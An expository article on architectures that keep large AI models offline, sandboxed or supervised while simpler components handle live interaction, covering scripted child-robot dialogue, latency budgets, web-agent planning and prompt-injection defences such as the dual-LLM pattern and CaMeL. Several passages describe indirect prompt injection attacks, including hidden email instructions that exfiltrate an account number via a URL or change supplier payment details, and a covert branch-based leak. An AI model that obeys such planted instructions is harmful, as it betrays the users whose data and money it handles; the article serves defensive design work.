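# Keeping Foundation Models Offline or Sandboxed While Stricter Rules Govern Live Interaction

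## What is separated, and why

Some systems that depend on a large AI model keep it away from the people they serve. The large model does its work before a user arrives, or runs inside a closed environment, while a smaller system under stricter rules handles the live interaction. Social robots, software agents, driverless cars and industrial robots all have versions of this arrangement. Designers give up some of the large model's abilities in exchange for behaviour they can describe in advance and, often, faster responses.

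*Dialogic Learning in Child-Robot Interaction* (Malnatsky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes perhaps the simplest case, a small humanoid robot called Leo that discussed books with 100 children aged nine to eleven over four weekly sessions. Beforehand, a language model wrote questions, remarks and jokes to suit each child's book, and human moderators reviewed them. During the conversation, Leo followed a fixed script with these sentences inserted, so it said only what had been prepared, whatever the child said.

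That safety makes the robot less flexible. Vrins (2025), writing about robots in education, points out that a fully scripted robot cannot cope when a child changes the subject, and cannot take up the child's interests. The second limitation is less of a problem in Leo's case, since the language model worked from a short profile of each child. But a profile records what a child liked when somebody last asked, so the script cannot respond if the child would rather talk about a new dog than about Peter Pan.

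### The vocabulary

*A Taxonomy of Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a foundation model as a large model that is pretrained on massive amounts of broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Many current models handle images or sound as well as text. Here, "the large model" means the foundation model in whichever design is being discussed.

The offline phase is the work done before a live encounter, when no user is waiting and the model's output has no direct effect on the world. The live phase begins when the system has to answer a user or act by a deadline. An artifact is anything that passes from the offline phase to the live system, such as approved text, a program, a plan, a rule or a smaller trained model. Leo's prepared questions are artifacts, and so is the compact driving model that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, trains from a much larger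 one. Coverage is the share of live requests that the prepared artifacts can handle.

"Offline" here refers to when a model runs, not whether it has an internet connection. The model that wrote Leo's questions could have run in a distant data centre and still have been offline, because no child was waiting for it. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which data, networks, credentials and tools a model or program can access. It doesn't restrict timing, so a sandboxed model may well be running live.

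"Policy" is more confusing, because organisations use it to mean a set of rules, such as a ban on giving medical advice, while roboticists use it to mean a function that maps the current situation to an action. This function is often written π(*a* | *s*), the probability of action *a* in state *s*. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) uses the word both ways: it calls foundation models learned statistical policies and also refers to the safety policies that such models should follow. "Live rules" is a clearer name for the explicit limits on what a system may say or do, and "control policy" for the function that picks actions.

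Three more terms describe how live rules take effect. A runtime monitor checks proposed actions, or the current state, against the rules while the system runs. A safety filter blocks or alters an action so that it complies. A fallback is a simple, approved behaviour used when no proposed action passes the check or the deadline expires. Names for these parts vary by field. Ramnauth and colleagues note that a "supervisor" in robotics is usually a certified safety controller, while in work on foundation models it is often just a second model that critiques the first. Zhou, Lu and colleagues, in *Analysis of Architecture Options for Foundation-Model-Based Agents*, complain more generally that software architects lack a common vocabulary for these designs.

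### Three degrees of separation

Designs differ in where the large model is while the user waits, and what it can do from there.

In Leo's case the large model is **absent** from the live session because it finishes its work before the child sits down. The live system doesn't call it, so the child never waits for it and nothing the child says can reach it.

In an **isolated** design, the large model runs during the live phase, but inside a sandbox, and can return only restricted kinds of values. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a software agent that has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. If a single model both reads the files and sends the email, a malicious file can contain an instruction to send other files to an attacker. In the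 safer design, the system starts a separate model for each file. That model has no harmful tools and can only answer yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. The most a malicious file can do is cause the model to count it as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by writing a real invoice.

Restricting the isolated model to a one-bit answer, yes or no, matters here as much as the sandbox does, because a written summary might carry the malicious instruction to the model that sends the email.

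In a **supervised** system, the large model runs live and proposes actions, and a separate component controls whether they go ahead. Ramnauth and colleagues built such a system, the Grounded Observer, and applied it to small talk, in-home autism therapy and calming pupils in schools. A base model drafts what to say or do. An observer model compares the draft with human-written constraints held outside the base model, then passes it, blocks it, sends it back for another attempt or redirects the conversation.

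The observer is a model that judges social behaviour, so it can be wrong, and Ramnauth and colleagues do not claim that it offers an absolute guarantee. When a rule concerns something simpler than tone, ordinary software can supervise instead. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a runtime monitor that withdraws certain tools from an agent as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. The monitor then denies any call to those tools.

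A design is strictly offline only if the large model is absent. Isolated and supervised models are live because the user waits for them and they respond to inputs that no reviewer has seen. Published systems often combine these degrees of separation. *StoryBuddy* (2022), a storytelling chatbot, let parents choose and edit AI-written questions in advance, as Leo's moderators did, but the chatbot then judged the child's answers on the spot. Dongol's agent has a complete plan before any untrusted content arrives, but a live model carries out steps such as summarising, and a monitor checks every tool call. A label such as "offline" or "sandboxed" is therefore a poor description of a whole product. It is more informative to check what the large model can still affect in each part once the user has arrived.

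### Capability, latency and control

The separation trades capability, latency and control against one another. Capability is the range of requests a system can handle and how well it handles them. Latency is the time the system takes to respond to an input. Control, which is harder to measure, is the extent to which designers can say in advance what the system will and will not do, and can rely on that even when a user or an outsider tries to make it behave otherwise.

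Large models are strong on capability but make the other two harder to achieve, starting with control. A language model usually produces text by drawing each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness, but this helps only so much because users rarely phrase things exactly the same way twice, and Ramnauth and colleagues report that minor changes in the phrasing or order of a prompt can produce qualitatively different responses. Models also don't reliably follow written instructions. Malnatsky and colleagues kept their model out of the live dialogue partly because language models often stray from scripts whose sequence serves a teaching purpose.

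A check on single replies can miss problems that develop over a long conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues describe systems that drift. Each reply is acceptable by itself, but over many turns a tutor becomes too advanced, or a supportive companion starts giving advice it should not give. Leo cannot drift in this way because its designers fixed both the wording and the order of its script.

Latency arises partly because a language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece requires another pass through a network that may have billions of parameters. If the model runs in a remote data centre, sending data there and back adds to the delay. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of robots that use language models and names latency, inconsistency and unpredictability as basic limitations that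 undermine a robot's ability to perceive in real time. Some of the robots in the review use the language model for planning and conventional rules for execution, in part to reduce the delay. How much a delay matters depends on the job. Someone waiting for a written report will tolerate a minute, but a conversation becomes awkward after a few seconds, and a robot arm next to a person's hand has far less time to respond.

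The three degrees of separation balance speed, control and capability differently. Taking the large model out of the live phase reduces both delay and the difficulty of control, but it loses the most capability. Isolation still leaves the user waiting for the model, and it gives control only over what comes out of the sandbox. Supervision preserves most of the model's range, but checking adds to the time the model takes. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that heavy layers of checks can slow a system and irritate its users.

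A system can easily score well on control if its designers ignore capability. A robot that could speak only one approved sentence, for example, would be perfectly safe but useless. Dongol's security criterion compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never follows instructions in untrusted content. An agent whose monitor denies every tool call passes trivially, so Dongol says somebody has to check separately that the agent completes its tasks.

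### Instructions hidden in the input

Variable output and slow generation are weaknesses even when nobody is attacking the system. The remaining problem for control is attackers, who can hide instructions in content that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. This is called indirect prompt injection. (In a direct injection, the user types the instructions.) Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat the two alike, but the distinction matters here because an indirect injection can turn a system against a user who has done nothing wrong.

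In Dongol's smallest example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. None of this requires sending anything out. But the agent can also fetch web pages, and the email comes from an attacker who has included an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site with Alice's account number in the address. If the model follows it, the page request sends the attacker her account number. The attack can work because Alice's task and the attacker's text are both in the model's prompt, and the model has no reliable way to treat the first as an instruction and the second only as material to summarise.

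Attackers have begun to use indirect prompt injection. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covered research by another security company, Barracuda, on emails that combine a conventional lure for the human reader with a hidden instruction for the assistant that summarises the inbox. One invoice email contained an instruction to add a false priority task that changed a supplier's payment details. Attackers hid the instructions in page code comments, text styled to be invisible, and zero-width characters. Both companies sell defences, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it described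 was. Their findings are good evidence that attackers are trying the method, but poor evidence of how often it succeeds.

Better training and detection make such attacks harder, but nobody has shown that they prevent every attack. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them, and adds that a benchmark of known attacks cannot prove that no attack works. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a reason for separation that does not depend on the model getting better. They assume the model will sometimes be fooled, and argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, the surrounding system must make it impossible for that input to trigger any harmful action.

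Nothing that turns up during the live phase can reach a model that is kept offline. The model still reads material offline, though, and a hidden instruction in a book summary could spoil a draft. Human reviewers would then have to catch the problem, and they can only do so in text they actually read. Leo's moderators concentrated on the sentences that an automatic evaluator had scored low and only glanced at the rest.

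### Two older ideas

Engineers were limiting complicated components with simple ones long before foundation models existed. In robotics, runtime assurance pairs an uncertified high-performance controller with a simpler, verified safety controller. A monitor watches the machine's state and switches to the safety controller when safety is at risk. The Simplex architecture for control systems is the classic version. The safety controller must be simple enough to analyse, but it doesn't have to be good at the task. The resulting guarantee holds regardless of how the high-performance controller acquired its behaviour.

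What Ramnauth and colleagues want to carry over to foundation models is this division between capability and assurance. They write a conversation in the form that control engineers use for a machine:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *ξ*ₜ)

The next state depends on the current state *s*, the action *a* and an uncertain element *ξ*, which includes whatever the user does. Safety means that a system that starts inside a set of acceptable states never leaves it. For a robot arm, engineers can often measure the state and predict the next one well enough to prove something about safety. A conversation with an upset child can be written in the same form, but its state is hard to estimate, and a norm such as "be empathetic" does not define a set with a clear edge. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties, which are why the borrowed idea gives firmer results for motion and software actions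 than for talk.

The other ancestor is the program that translates a request once and leaves the rest to conventional software. In LLM+P, for instance, a language model restates a planning problem in a formal language, and a classical solver solves it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a similar design for software agents, called plan-then-execute, in which the agent produces its entire plan before it takes in any outside data and keeps the plan fixed during execution. The user waits while the model plans, so the planning is not strictly offline. The boundary here is the first piece of untrusted data, whereas for Leo it is the child's arrival.

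A fixed plan protects the choice of actions but not their content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this with a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, with the recipient already filled in. An instruction planted in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the address, but it can still rewrite the entire body of the email.

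## Deciding what runs offline and what runs live

A designer can write a fixed plan only for tasks whose steps can be worked out before the live data arrives. Most products mix such tasks with others. Callers to an imaginary clinic, for example, ask about opening hours, book appointments, describe symptoms and ask whether they can take two medicines together. After each call, the clinic sends a letter. It would be unwise to prepare all of this in advance or to leave all of it to a live model, so the clinic has to sort the tasks.

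### Four questions for each task

*Can somebody set the steps before the system receives live data?* For a booking, they can. The system finds the caller's record, looks up free appointments, reads some out, asks the caller to confirm one and books it. The caller supplies a name and a date but doesn't change the procedure. The procedure can include branches, such as offering the waiting list when no appointment is free, as long as somebody wrote them beforehand.

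Whether a task runs offline or live depends partly on how soon the answer is needed. A caller expects a reply within a second or two, while the letter can wait until the evening. A large model that is too slow for the call can still write the letter.

Whether a model can act live depends partly on how bad an error would be and whether anyone could undo it. A caller given the wrong opening time may waste a trip, and staff can move an appointment. Bad advice about medicines could injure a caller before anyone notices. Where errors are easy to reverse, a live model can act first and staff can correct it later. Otherwise the system needs approved content, or a check before it acts. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial voice agent for patients that pauses to verify before sensitive actions. After booking an appointment,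 the agent also queries the scheduling system to confirm that the booking exists.

Whether to prepare answers offline depends partly on how varied the requests are. If thirty questions account for most calls, staff can write and approve thirty answers, but if nearly every call is new, even good prepared answers will cover few of them.

The clinic can then work through the answers in order. If nobody can specify the steps in advance, the task needs a live model or a person. Otherwise, the clinic can check a log of past requests to see how many could be answered with prepared material. It can then rule out live components that are too slow to meet the deadline, and decide how much checking the rest needs based on the harm an error could do.

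| Task | Can staff fix the steps? | Deadline | Plausible bad error | Variety | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | Yes | About a second | Wasted trip | Low | Approved answer |
| Booking | Yes | About a second per turn | Wrong slot, easy to change | Low | Fixed program; caller confirms |
| Describing a symptom | Yes, but a model must interpret the description | About a second per turn | Missed emergency | High | Model picks from a short list of categories; doubtful cases go to a nurse |
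| Combining medicines | Not reliably | About a second per turn | Injury | High | Nurse |
| Letter after the call | Yes | Hours | Wrong instruction, which staff can catch | High | Large model drafts; staff check |

Neither arrangement works for questions about medicines, because they vary too much for prepared answers to cover, and letting a live model answer them unchecked is too dangerous.

### Three classes of web task

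Researchers at UC Berkeley have studied the question about fixed steps in detail for software agents that use websites. Most web agents run in a loop in which the model looks at a page, chooses and carries out an action, and looks again. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) propose plan-then-execute instead, with a complete program as the plan. The model writes the program from the user's request and a description of the website's functions, and an ordinary interpreter runs it. They sort tasks into three classes by how well this would work.

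In the first class, called "safe", a fixed program is enough. For example, a program can add the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to a shopping cart by searching, filtering by price, sorting by rating and choosing the top result. No language model runs while the program reads the site, so none can be fooled by an instruction hidden in a review.

"Safe with influence" covers tasks whose steps are fixed but which need a model to interpret some text, such as summarising the reviews of the best-rated headphones. As in the invoice example, the model that reads the text has no tools and can return only a restricted kind of value. An attacker can still corrupt that value, which may be serious. For example, if a program approves any code change that a model judges valid, a malicious author who fools the model gets the change approved, even though the program runs as its writer intended.

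The last class is "replan-needed", in which the steps themselves depend on content that the system reads along the way.

To find out how common each class is, Piet and colleagues classified the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and other sites. Annotators judged whether somebody could write the program for each task ahead of time. One annotator labelled each site's tasks, and then all six reviewed the labels together until they agreed. They put 699 of 860 tasks (81%) in the first class, 161 (19%) in the second and none in the third. A fixed program sufficed for 91% of tasks on the code-hosting service but for only 2 of the 23 Wikipedia tasks, because those mostly involve finding something in prose.

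The total differs from the 812 tasks that *Secure-CUA* (2026) gives as WebArena's size. This could be because tasks that span two sites were counted once under each, which would hardly change the percentages.

A more important limitation is that nobody ran an agent. The annotators assumed that every site offered a complete, trusted set of functions with clearly defined inputs and outputs, which is why Piet and colleagues call their result an upper bound. The main practical obstacle is that many sites don't provide such functions. A function called "add to cart" always does the same thing, but a click at a given position might open a product or buy it, depending on what the page shows, so a program made of clicks is hard to write without seeing the page. WebArena's forum has only 16 functions that programs can call directly, enough for 33% of its 129 tasks. Developers can build the missing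 functions by automating a browser, but they then have to update them whenever the site changes and make sure that no hostile text on the site influenced the code while a model was helping to write it.

A program written in advance may fail when it runs, even if it has the right functions. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for "furnture". A fixed program searches for the misspelled word, finds nothing and stops. A live agent would probably notice the empty result and correct the spelling. Programmers can add retries for the failures they foresee, or have the system clarify the request before it writes the program, but they won't foresee every failure.

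The choice of benchmark also affects the results, especially the zero. WebArena marks tasks automatically, so its tasks tend to have a clear goal and a checkable result, while people often ask for vaguer things. Other benchmarks might divide differently. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), 79 of 300 tasks depend on audio or video, such as speech in a podcast. Many of these would probably need a model to interpret the recording, which would move them from the first class to the second. The 81% figure is good evidence that many routine web tasks don't inherently need a model to choose each step, but much weaker evidence about what share of real requests a prepared system could handle today.

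### "Read my email and do what it asks"

Better website functions would not help with every task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to open the inbox, find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. Before the agent opens the email, nobody can know whether the task is to move a meeting, send a budget or delete a folder.

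The usual defence of never following instructions in untrusted content does not work here, because the agent's task is to follow them. If an attacker forges the boss's address, or the boss forwards a message with a hidden instruction, the agent cannot reliably tell the attacker's request from the one the user wanted carried out.

A designer can narrow the request. "If my boss proposes a new time for our meeting, move the meeting" belongs to the second class, because the only possible action is moving one meeting and the model only has to extract a time. Alternatively, the system can stop after reading the email, list the requests in it and let the user choose. The user's choice is then a new request, and the system can write a program for it. Chow and colleagues suggest something similar for requirements that come up during execution.

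If neither approach is practical, Piet and colleagues would allow a live loop only after the user agrees to it, and only if the agent has read-only access or must get approval for each change. This works better for rare requests than for frequent ones, since people who have to approve everything soon stop reading what they approve. Piet and colleagues also prefer a live agent for websites that change often, open-ended exploration, and jobs that span many sites that nobody has prepared.

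### Drawing up a latency budget

To find out whether a live component fits the deadline, a designer lists every step between the user's input and the start of the response, and adds up the longest time each might take:

*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ ≤ *D*

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the worst-case times of the steps and *D* is the deadline. If two steps run in parallel, only the slower one counts. But if they compete for the same processor, times measured separately will be too low. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes a speech system in which one part writes text and another turns it into sound. Together they must process each 80-millisecond slice of audio within 80 milliseconds. Each part could meet that limit alone while the pair misses it, and the delay would then grow as slices queue up.

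How quickly a system must reply in conversation depends on how natural the conversation has to feel. According to *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support conversations, people typically leave about 200 milliseconds between turns, and delays under about a second still feel fluid. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) cites a finding that delays over four seconds made conversations with virtual agents noticeably worse.

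Suppose the clinic sets a deadline of one second. The table compares a prepared answer with a reply from a live large model, in milliseconds. The speech recognition and synthesis figures use the midpoints of the ranges in *HEART* for the typical case and the upper ends for the slow case. The 500 milliseconds for a typical model reply is that benchmark's design target for the first piece of text. Figures marked † are illustrative.

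| Live step | Prepared answer, slow case | Live model, typical case | Live model, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the end of speech and transcribe it | 300 | 225 | 300 |
| Select or generate the reply | 50† | 500 | 1,500† |
| Check the reply against the live rules | 50† | 50† | 50† |
| Begin synthesising speech | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| Network | 100† | 50† | 100† |
| **Total** | **700** | **975** | **2,150** |

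The live model meets the deadline in the typical case but misses it by more than a second in the slow case, while the prepared answer meets it in both. In practice, the clinic would replace these numbers with its own measurements, because the ranges in *HEART* describe usual times rather than maximums. The typical case also understates the live model's delay, because a safety filter often needs a whole sentence before it can approve anything, and a sentence takes longer to generate than its first word.

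A system with a low average response time can still have slow turns. *Voice-Light* (2026), a voice agent built around a live language model, had a median response time of 758 milliseconds and a mean of 932 over 36 turns, but its slowest turn took 1,652. Users notice such delays, and are more likely to encounter one in a long conversation. If 5% of replies are late, independently of one another, the chance of at least one late reply in ten turns is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

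Engineers therefore often look at the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of responses arrive, as *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* (2026) does for AI traffic on mobile networks. One response in twenty can still take longer. A remote model has no guaranteed maximum response time, so the designer has to set one with a timeout that triggers a fallback. On the clinic's line, the fallback could be a recorded "Let me check that for you." Such fillers make a wait feel shorter, but they don't help if the system misheard the question.

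The measurements also have to include everything the caller waits for. In the Spanish phone study, three voice agents timed from outside had median waits of about 2.4 to 3.1 seconds. The delays reported by the agents' own software left out most of the time the call spent in transport. All three medians would fail a one-second deadline and pass a four-second one. Even the slow case in the clinic's budget passes at four seconds, so the deadline should be chosen before looking at the results.

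### A slow model that advises a fast one

A large model that misses the deadline can still contribute during the live phase if no other component has to wait for its output. In a two-speed arrangement, a fast model or controller acts at every step, while a slow model analyzes the situation in the background and periodically sends guidance. The fast part uses the latest guidance until more arrives. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) applies this to a humanoid robot, with a large vision-language model as the slow part and a small network that outputs movements as the fast part. The slow model can then be made larger without delaying the robot's reactions.

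The slow model takes *L* seconds to process a scene, so its advice is already *L* seconds out of date when it arrives. If new advice comes every *P* seconds, the old advice is *L* + *P* seconds out of date by the time the system replaces it. With a processing time of 1.5 seconds and new advice every second, the fast model is always acting on advice that is between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds out of date, which is long enough for a pedestrian to step into the road.

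Some advice stays valid longer than other advice. A driving instruction to take the next exit may hold for a minute, but a report that the lane is clear may be out of date in less than a second. *Action ControlNet* (2026), a study of robot arms, found that a delay mainly disrupts the transition between movements, while the goal and the rough plan usually remain valid.

Designers can reduce the problem in several ways. *Action ControlNet* (2026) gives the controller the movements the robot made during the delay, so the next movement continues from them. *TIC-VLA* (2026), a robot navigation system, gives the fast part the age of the advice and trains it to act on delayed advice. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) passes on the slow model's reasoning piece by piece, so the fast part doesn't have to wait for a finished conclusion. Tests must also include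 the delay. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) points out that some language-guided driving systems were evaluated on recorded drives, where a slow answer carries no penalty because the recording doesn't react to the car.

### The Latent Bridge experiments

Even fresh advice from the slow model is useful only if it contains information that the fast model lacks. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Latent Bridge*, tested this with two existing models of similar size on seven Atari games and the MetaDrive driving simulator. In the games, the fast model chose an action about 15 times a second. The slow model took about 1.5 seconds per response and produced roughly one piece of advice per second, so the fast model reused each piece for about 15 actions.

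Li and Shi compared three arrangements, in which the fast model played alone, received the slow model's advice as text, or received it through a "latent bridge". The bridge is a small trained network that converts the slow model's internal activations into eight vectors, which the fast model takes in alongside its normal input. Li and Shi left both models unchanged, apart from a small component they trained to turn the fast model's output into game actions.

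| Domain | Fast model alone | Text advice | Latent bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 273 | 401 | 628 |
| Road Runner | 0 | 475 | 608 |
| River Raid | 994 | 639 | 566 |
| MetaDrive, keeping lane | 71.2 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| MetaDrive, route with junctions | 87.8 | 85.1 | 85.1 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. The latent bridge did significantly better than text in Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, and the difference was not significant in the other five games. In River Raid, the fast model did best with no advice.

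Coupling did not help with driving either. Li and Shi suspected that keeping in lane might require too little planning, so they built a route where the car had to make the right turns to stay on course. The slow model received explicit cues about upcoming turns, but its advice still didn't improve the score. When the fast model sampled its actions instead of always taking the most probable one, text advice cut the score from 123.2 to 43.5. Replacing the bridge's output with zeros or random numbers did no harm, so the bridge contributed nothing useful. Li and Shi argue that driving depends mostly on quick visual reactions, which the fast model already handled, while the slow model's advice came late and described a single past moment.

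Across all eight domains, the gain from the latent bridge closely tracked the gain from text advice (*r* = 0.93), partly because Li and Shi trained the bridge to reproduce the effect of the text. It is still sensible to follow their rule of trying text advice first and building something more elaborate only if text advice beats the fast model alone.

The Road Runner result in the table needs caution. The fast model scored zero because its action component kept choosing to do nothing. After Li and Shi retrained that component to tolerate added text, the fast model alone scored 958, well above the 608 it had reached with the bridge, so it no longer needed advice. The samples are also small, with 12 episodes per arrangement in the games and six or eight in the simulator, so the study is better evidence that the value of advice depends on the task than of how much advice will help elsewhere.

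The latent bridge is also harder to control. Li and Shi found that its vectors don't correspond to words, so a reviewer can't read them and a text filter can't check them. If live rules have to apply to the advice itself, text is the better channel even where it scores lower.

### The case for a live large model

Separation would be a poor long-term choice if its main purpose were to avoid slow models, because live models are already fast enough for many conversations. *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of clinical voice agents, cites median times of 0.6 to 1.1 seconds for four hosted models to begin answering. *TASTE2* (2026) reports a March 2026 test in which ChatGPT's voice mode began to speak about 1.1 seconds after a short question and 2.2 seconds after a minute of speech. *Endpoint Anticipation for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue* (Udupa, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method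 that cut the delay by 505 milliseconds on average by predicting when the speaker would finish and starting work early. The method needed 28.4% more speculative computation, some of which is wasted when the prediction is wrong.

A live model can also handle input that nobody prepared for, such as a misspelled search or a child who would rather talk about a dog. These abilities improve as soon as developers switch to a better model, whereas a prepared system keeps its old artifacts until somebody produces and approves new ones.

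Preparation does not always save time, either. Chow and colleagues built an agent called Baya that writes its program while the user waits. It completed more tasks than two live agents but averaged 327 seconds per task, compared with the live agents' 87 and 60. Reusing programs would reduce the delay for common requests, but not for requests that nobody has made before.

These are good reasons to use a large model in the live phase for many tasks, but the fastest models are not usually the most capable. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the top-scoring models on *HEART* took 2 to 22 seconds to start answering. Their own model came close to those scores with a median of about 0.4 seconds, though they work for Hippocratic AI, the company that makes it. *When Patients Cut In* switched off extended reasoning in all four of its models because such variable delays are unacceptable in live voice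 agents. An offline model can take as long as necessary, so preparation may let users benefit from a stronger model than they could wait for in a live conversation.

Speed also does nothing about hidden instructions. A faster model simply reads the malicious email sooner.

A team can choose between the two designs for a particular task by running both on the same sample of real requests. Offline preparation has the stronger case if it covers most of the requests, fails harmlessly on the rest, and meets a deadline that the live model misses when it is slow. That case is stronger still if the system reads text from strangers and can take irreversible actions. A live model has the stronger case if it handles many requests well that the prepared material doesn't cover, its slow responses still meet the deadline, and a runtime monitor or a person can catch its errors before they do damage.

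Rare, serious errors are the hardest to rule out by testing. If a live model handles 300 test calls without a dangerous answer, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, a line that takes a thousand calls a day would give ten dangerous answers daily. The clinic's staff can read all thirty approved answers in an afternoon, but they would still have to test whether the system picks the right one.

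## Isolating the large model

The clinic's large model drafts the thirty approved answers and writes the letters after calls. It needs leaflets and the clinic's own rules to draft the answers, and the notes of one call to write a letter. It doesn't need the internet, the payroll or other patients' records. A sandbox prevents the model from accessing them, even if a malicious document contains instructions to look for them.

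### What a sandbox has to restrict

| Resource | What can go wrong without a limit | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The model's code sends patient data to an outside address, or fetches a page with a hidden instruction | Block every connection, then allow a few named addresses |
| Files | A faulty program deletes records, or a hostile one reads them | A private file system with copies of the files the job needs |
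| Credentials | Whoever controls the model can act as the clinic | No stored passwords; access tokens that expire quickly and cover one job |
| Tools | A hidden instruction turns into an action, such as a sent email | Only the tools the job needs |
| Personal data | One patient's details end up in another patient's letter | Remove names and other identifying details first |
| Computing time | An endless loop slows other jobs or runs up a bill | Caps on time, memory and number of calls |

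*AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba Cloud's commercial sandbox service. Each session gets its own virtual machine with a private file system and a separate network, and the service destroys the machine when the session ends. If a task needs a login, the agent can pause while a person types the password, so the agent never holds it.

By default, the service blocks inbound connections and traffic between sessions. A designer worried about leaks also has to control outbound traffic, because stolen data leaves that way. Piao and colleagues do not claim that the service stops prompt injection, and they leave that problem to the customer.

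If one limit fails, another can still stop an attack. In Dongol's example, the attacker could get Alice's account number because her agent could look it up, read a stranger's email and fetch a web page. Removing any one of these abilities would have stopped the attack.

### The model and the code it writes

A language model only produces text, often a program. Harm begins when other software acts on that text. The model and the program usually run on different machines, so a team can isolate one and forget to isolate the other.

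Suppose the clinic runs a program written by a model on a machine with no network connection, and sends the program's output back to the model so that it can correct its mistakes. If the program prints ten rows of patient records, those rows go to the company that hosts the model, even though the program itself can't reach the internet. *Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) describes this as normal for assistants that write and run code, which feed data previews, printed values and error messages back to the model.

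Isolating a model means limiting what it reads and which tools its text can trigger. A model that has never seen a patient record can still write a program that deletes them all, so its code needs to be isolated too. That means limiting the files, network connections and computing time the program gets when it runs.

### Every exit is a channel

A sandbox is useful only if something comes out of it, and anything that comes out, including error messages and logs, can carry a secret or an instruction. A program that fails to convert a diagnosis into a number may print the diagnosis in its error message. A log can contain a hidden instruction to the next assistant that reads it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an attacker can have the data sent out in a message that looks ordinary.

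Designers can limit how much information passes through an exit by restricting the type of value it accepts. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no carries one bit and a choice among eight symptom categories carries three. A note of 200 lower-case letters and spaces can carry about 950 bits, which is more than enough for an instruction. A thousand yes-or-no answers can carry as much, so designers also need to cap the number of answers.

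A fixed schema does the same for longer outputs. An appointment, for example, might consist of a date, a time and one of five clinics. Ordinary software outside the sandbox would reject anything else. Even one free-text "comments" field undoes much of this protection. If the output has to be free text, such as a letter, a size limit helps a little, but the main protection is having a person read it. Error reports need similar limits. Baya, the agent that writes its program while the user waits, returns only restricted error reports to its model.

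As with the invoices, none of these limits makes a value true.

### Two models with different powers

When the large model must read strangers' text during the live phase, the designer can divide the work between two models. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed this for assistants that handle private email, where a message might contain an instruction to delete the whole inbox. A privileged model can use tools but receives only the user's request and other trusted information. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools.

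Suppose a user asks the system to email Tom a summary of Monday's meeting notes. The privileged model writes a plan that includes Tom's address. Ordinary software fetches the notes and stores them in a variable, and the privileged model receives only the variable's name. The quarantined model then reads the notes and writes a summary, which the software stores in a second variable and sends to Tom.

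As with the emailed schedule, text hidden in the notes can change the message but not its recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a tampered message could contain sensitive data or new injections aimed at the user's coworkers. In one of Dongol's examples, an injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply. The attacker gets the notes when the fixed plan sends that reply, even though the injection added no action to the plan.

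### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, introduced CaMeL, which addresses this by also controlling where data can go. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after seeing little progress on the problem for two and a half years.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan as a Python program before it sees any untrusted data. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy. If the meeting notes are private to the finance team and Tom isn't on it, a policy can block sending him a summary of them, even if the summary looks harmless.

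This tracking can miss information that leaks through the program's choices. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan takes one of two branches depending on the quarantined model's answer. An attacker makes the answer 1 exactly when a private value is 1, so anyone who can see which branch the agent took learns the value, even though no message contains it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python, such as exceptions that redirect a program, make strong guarantees about information flow difficult, and it recommends a smaller, purpose-built language.

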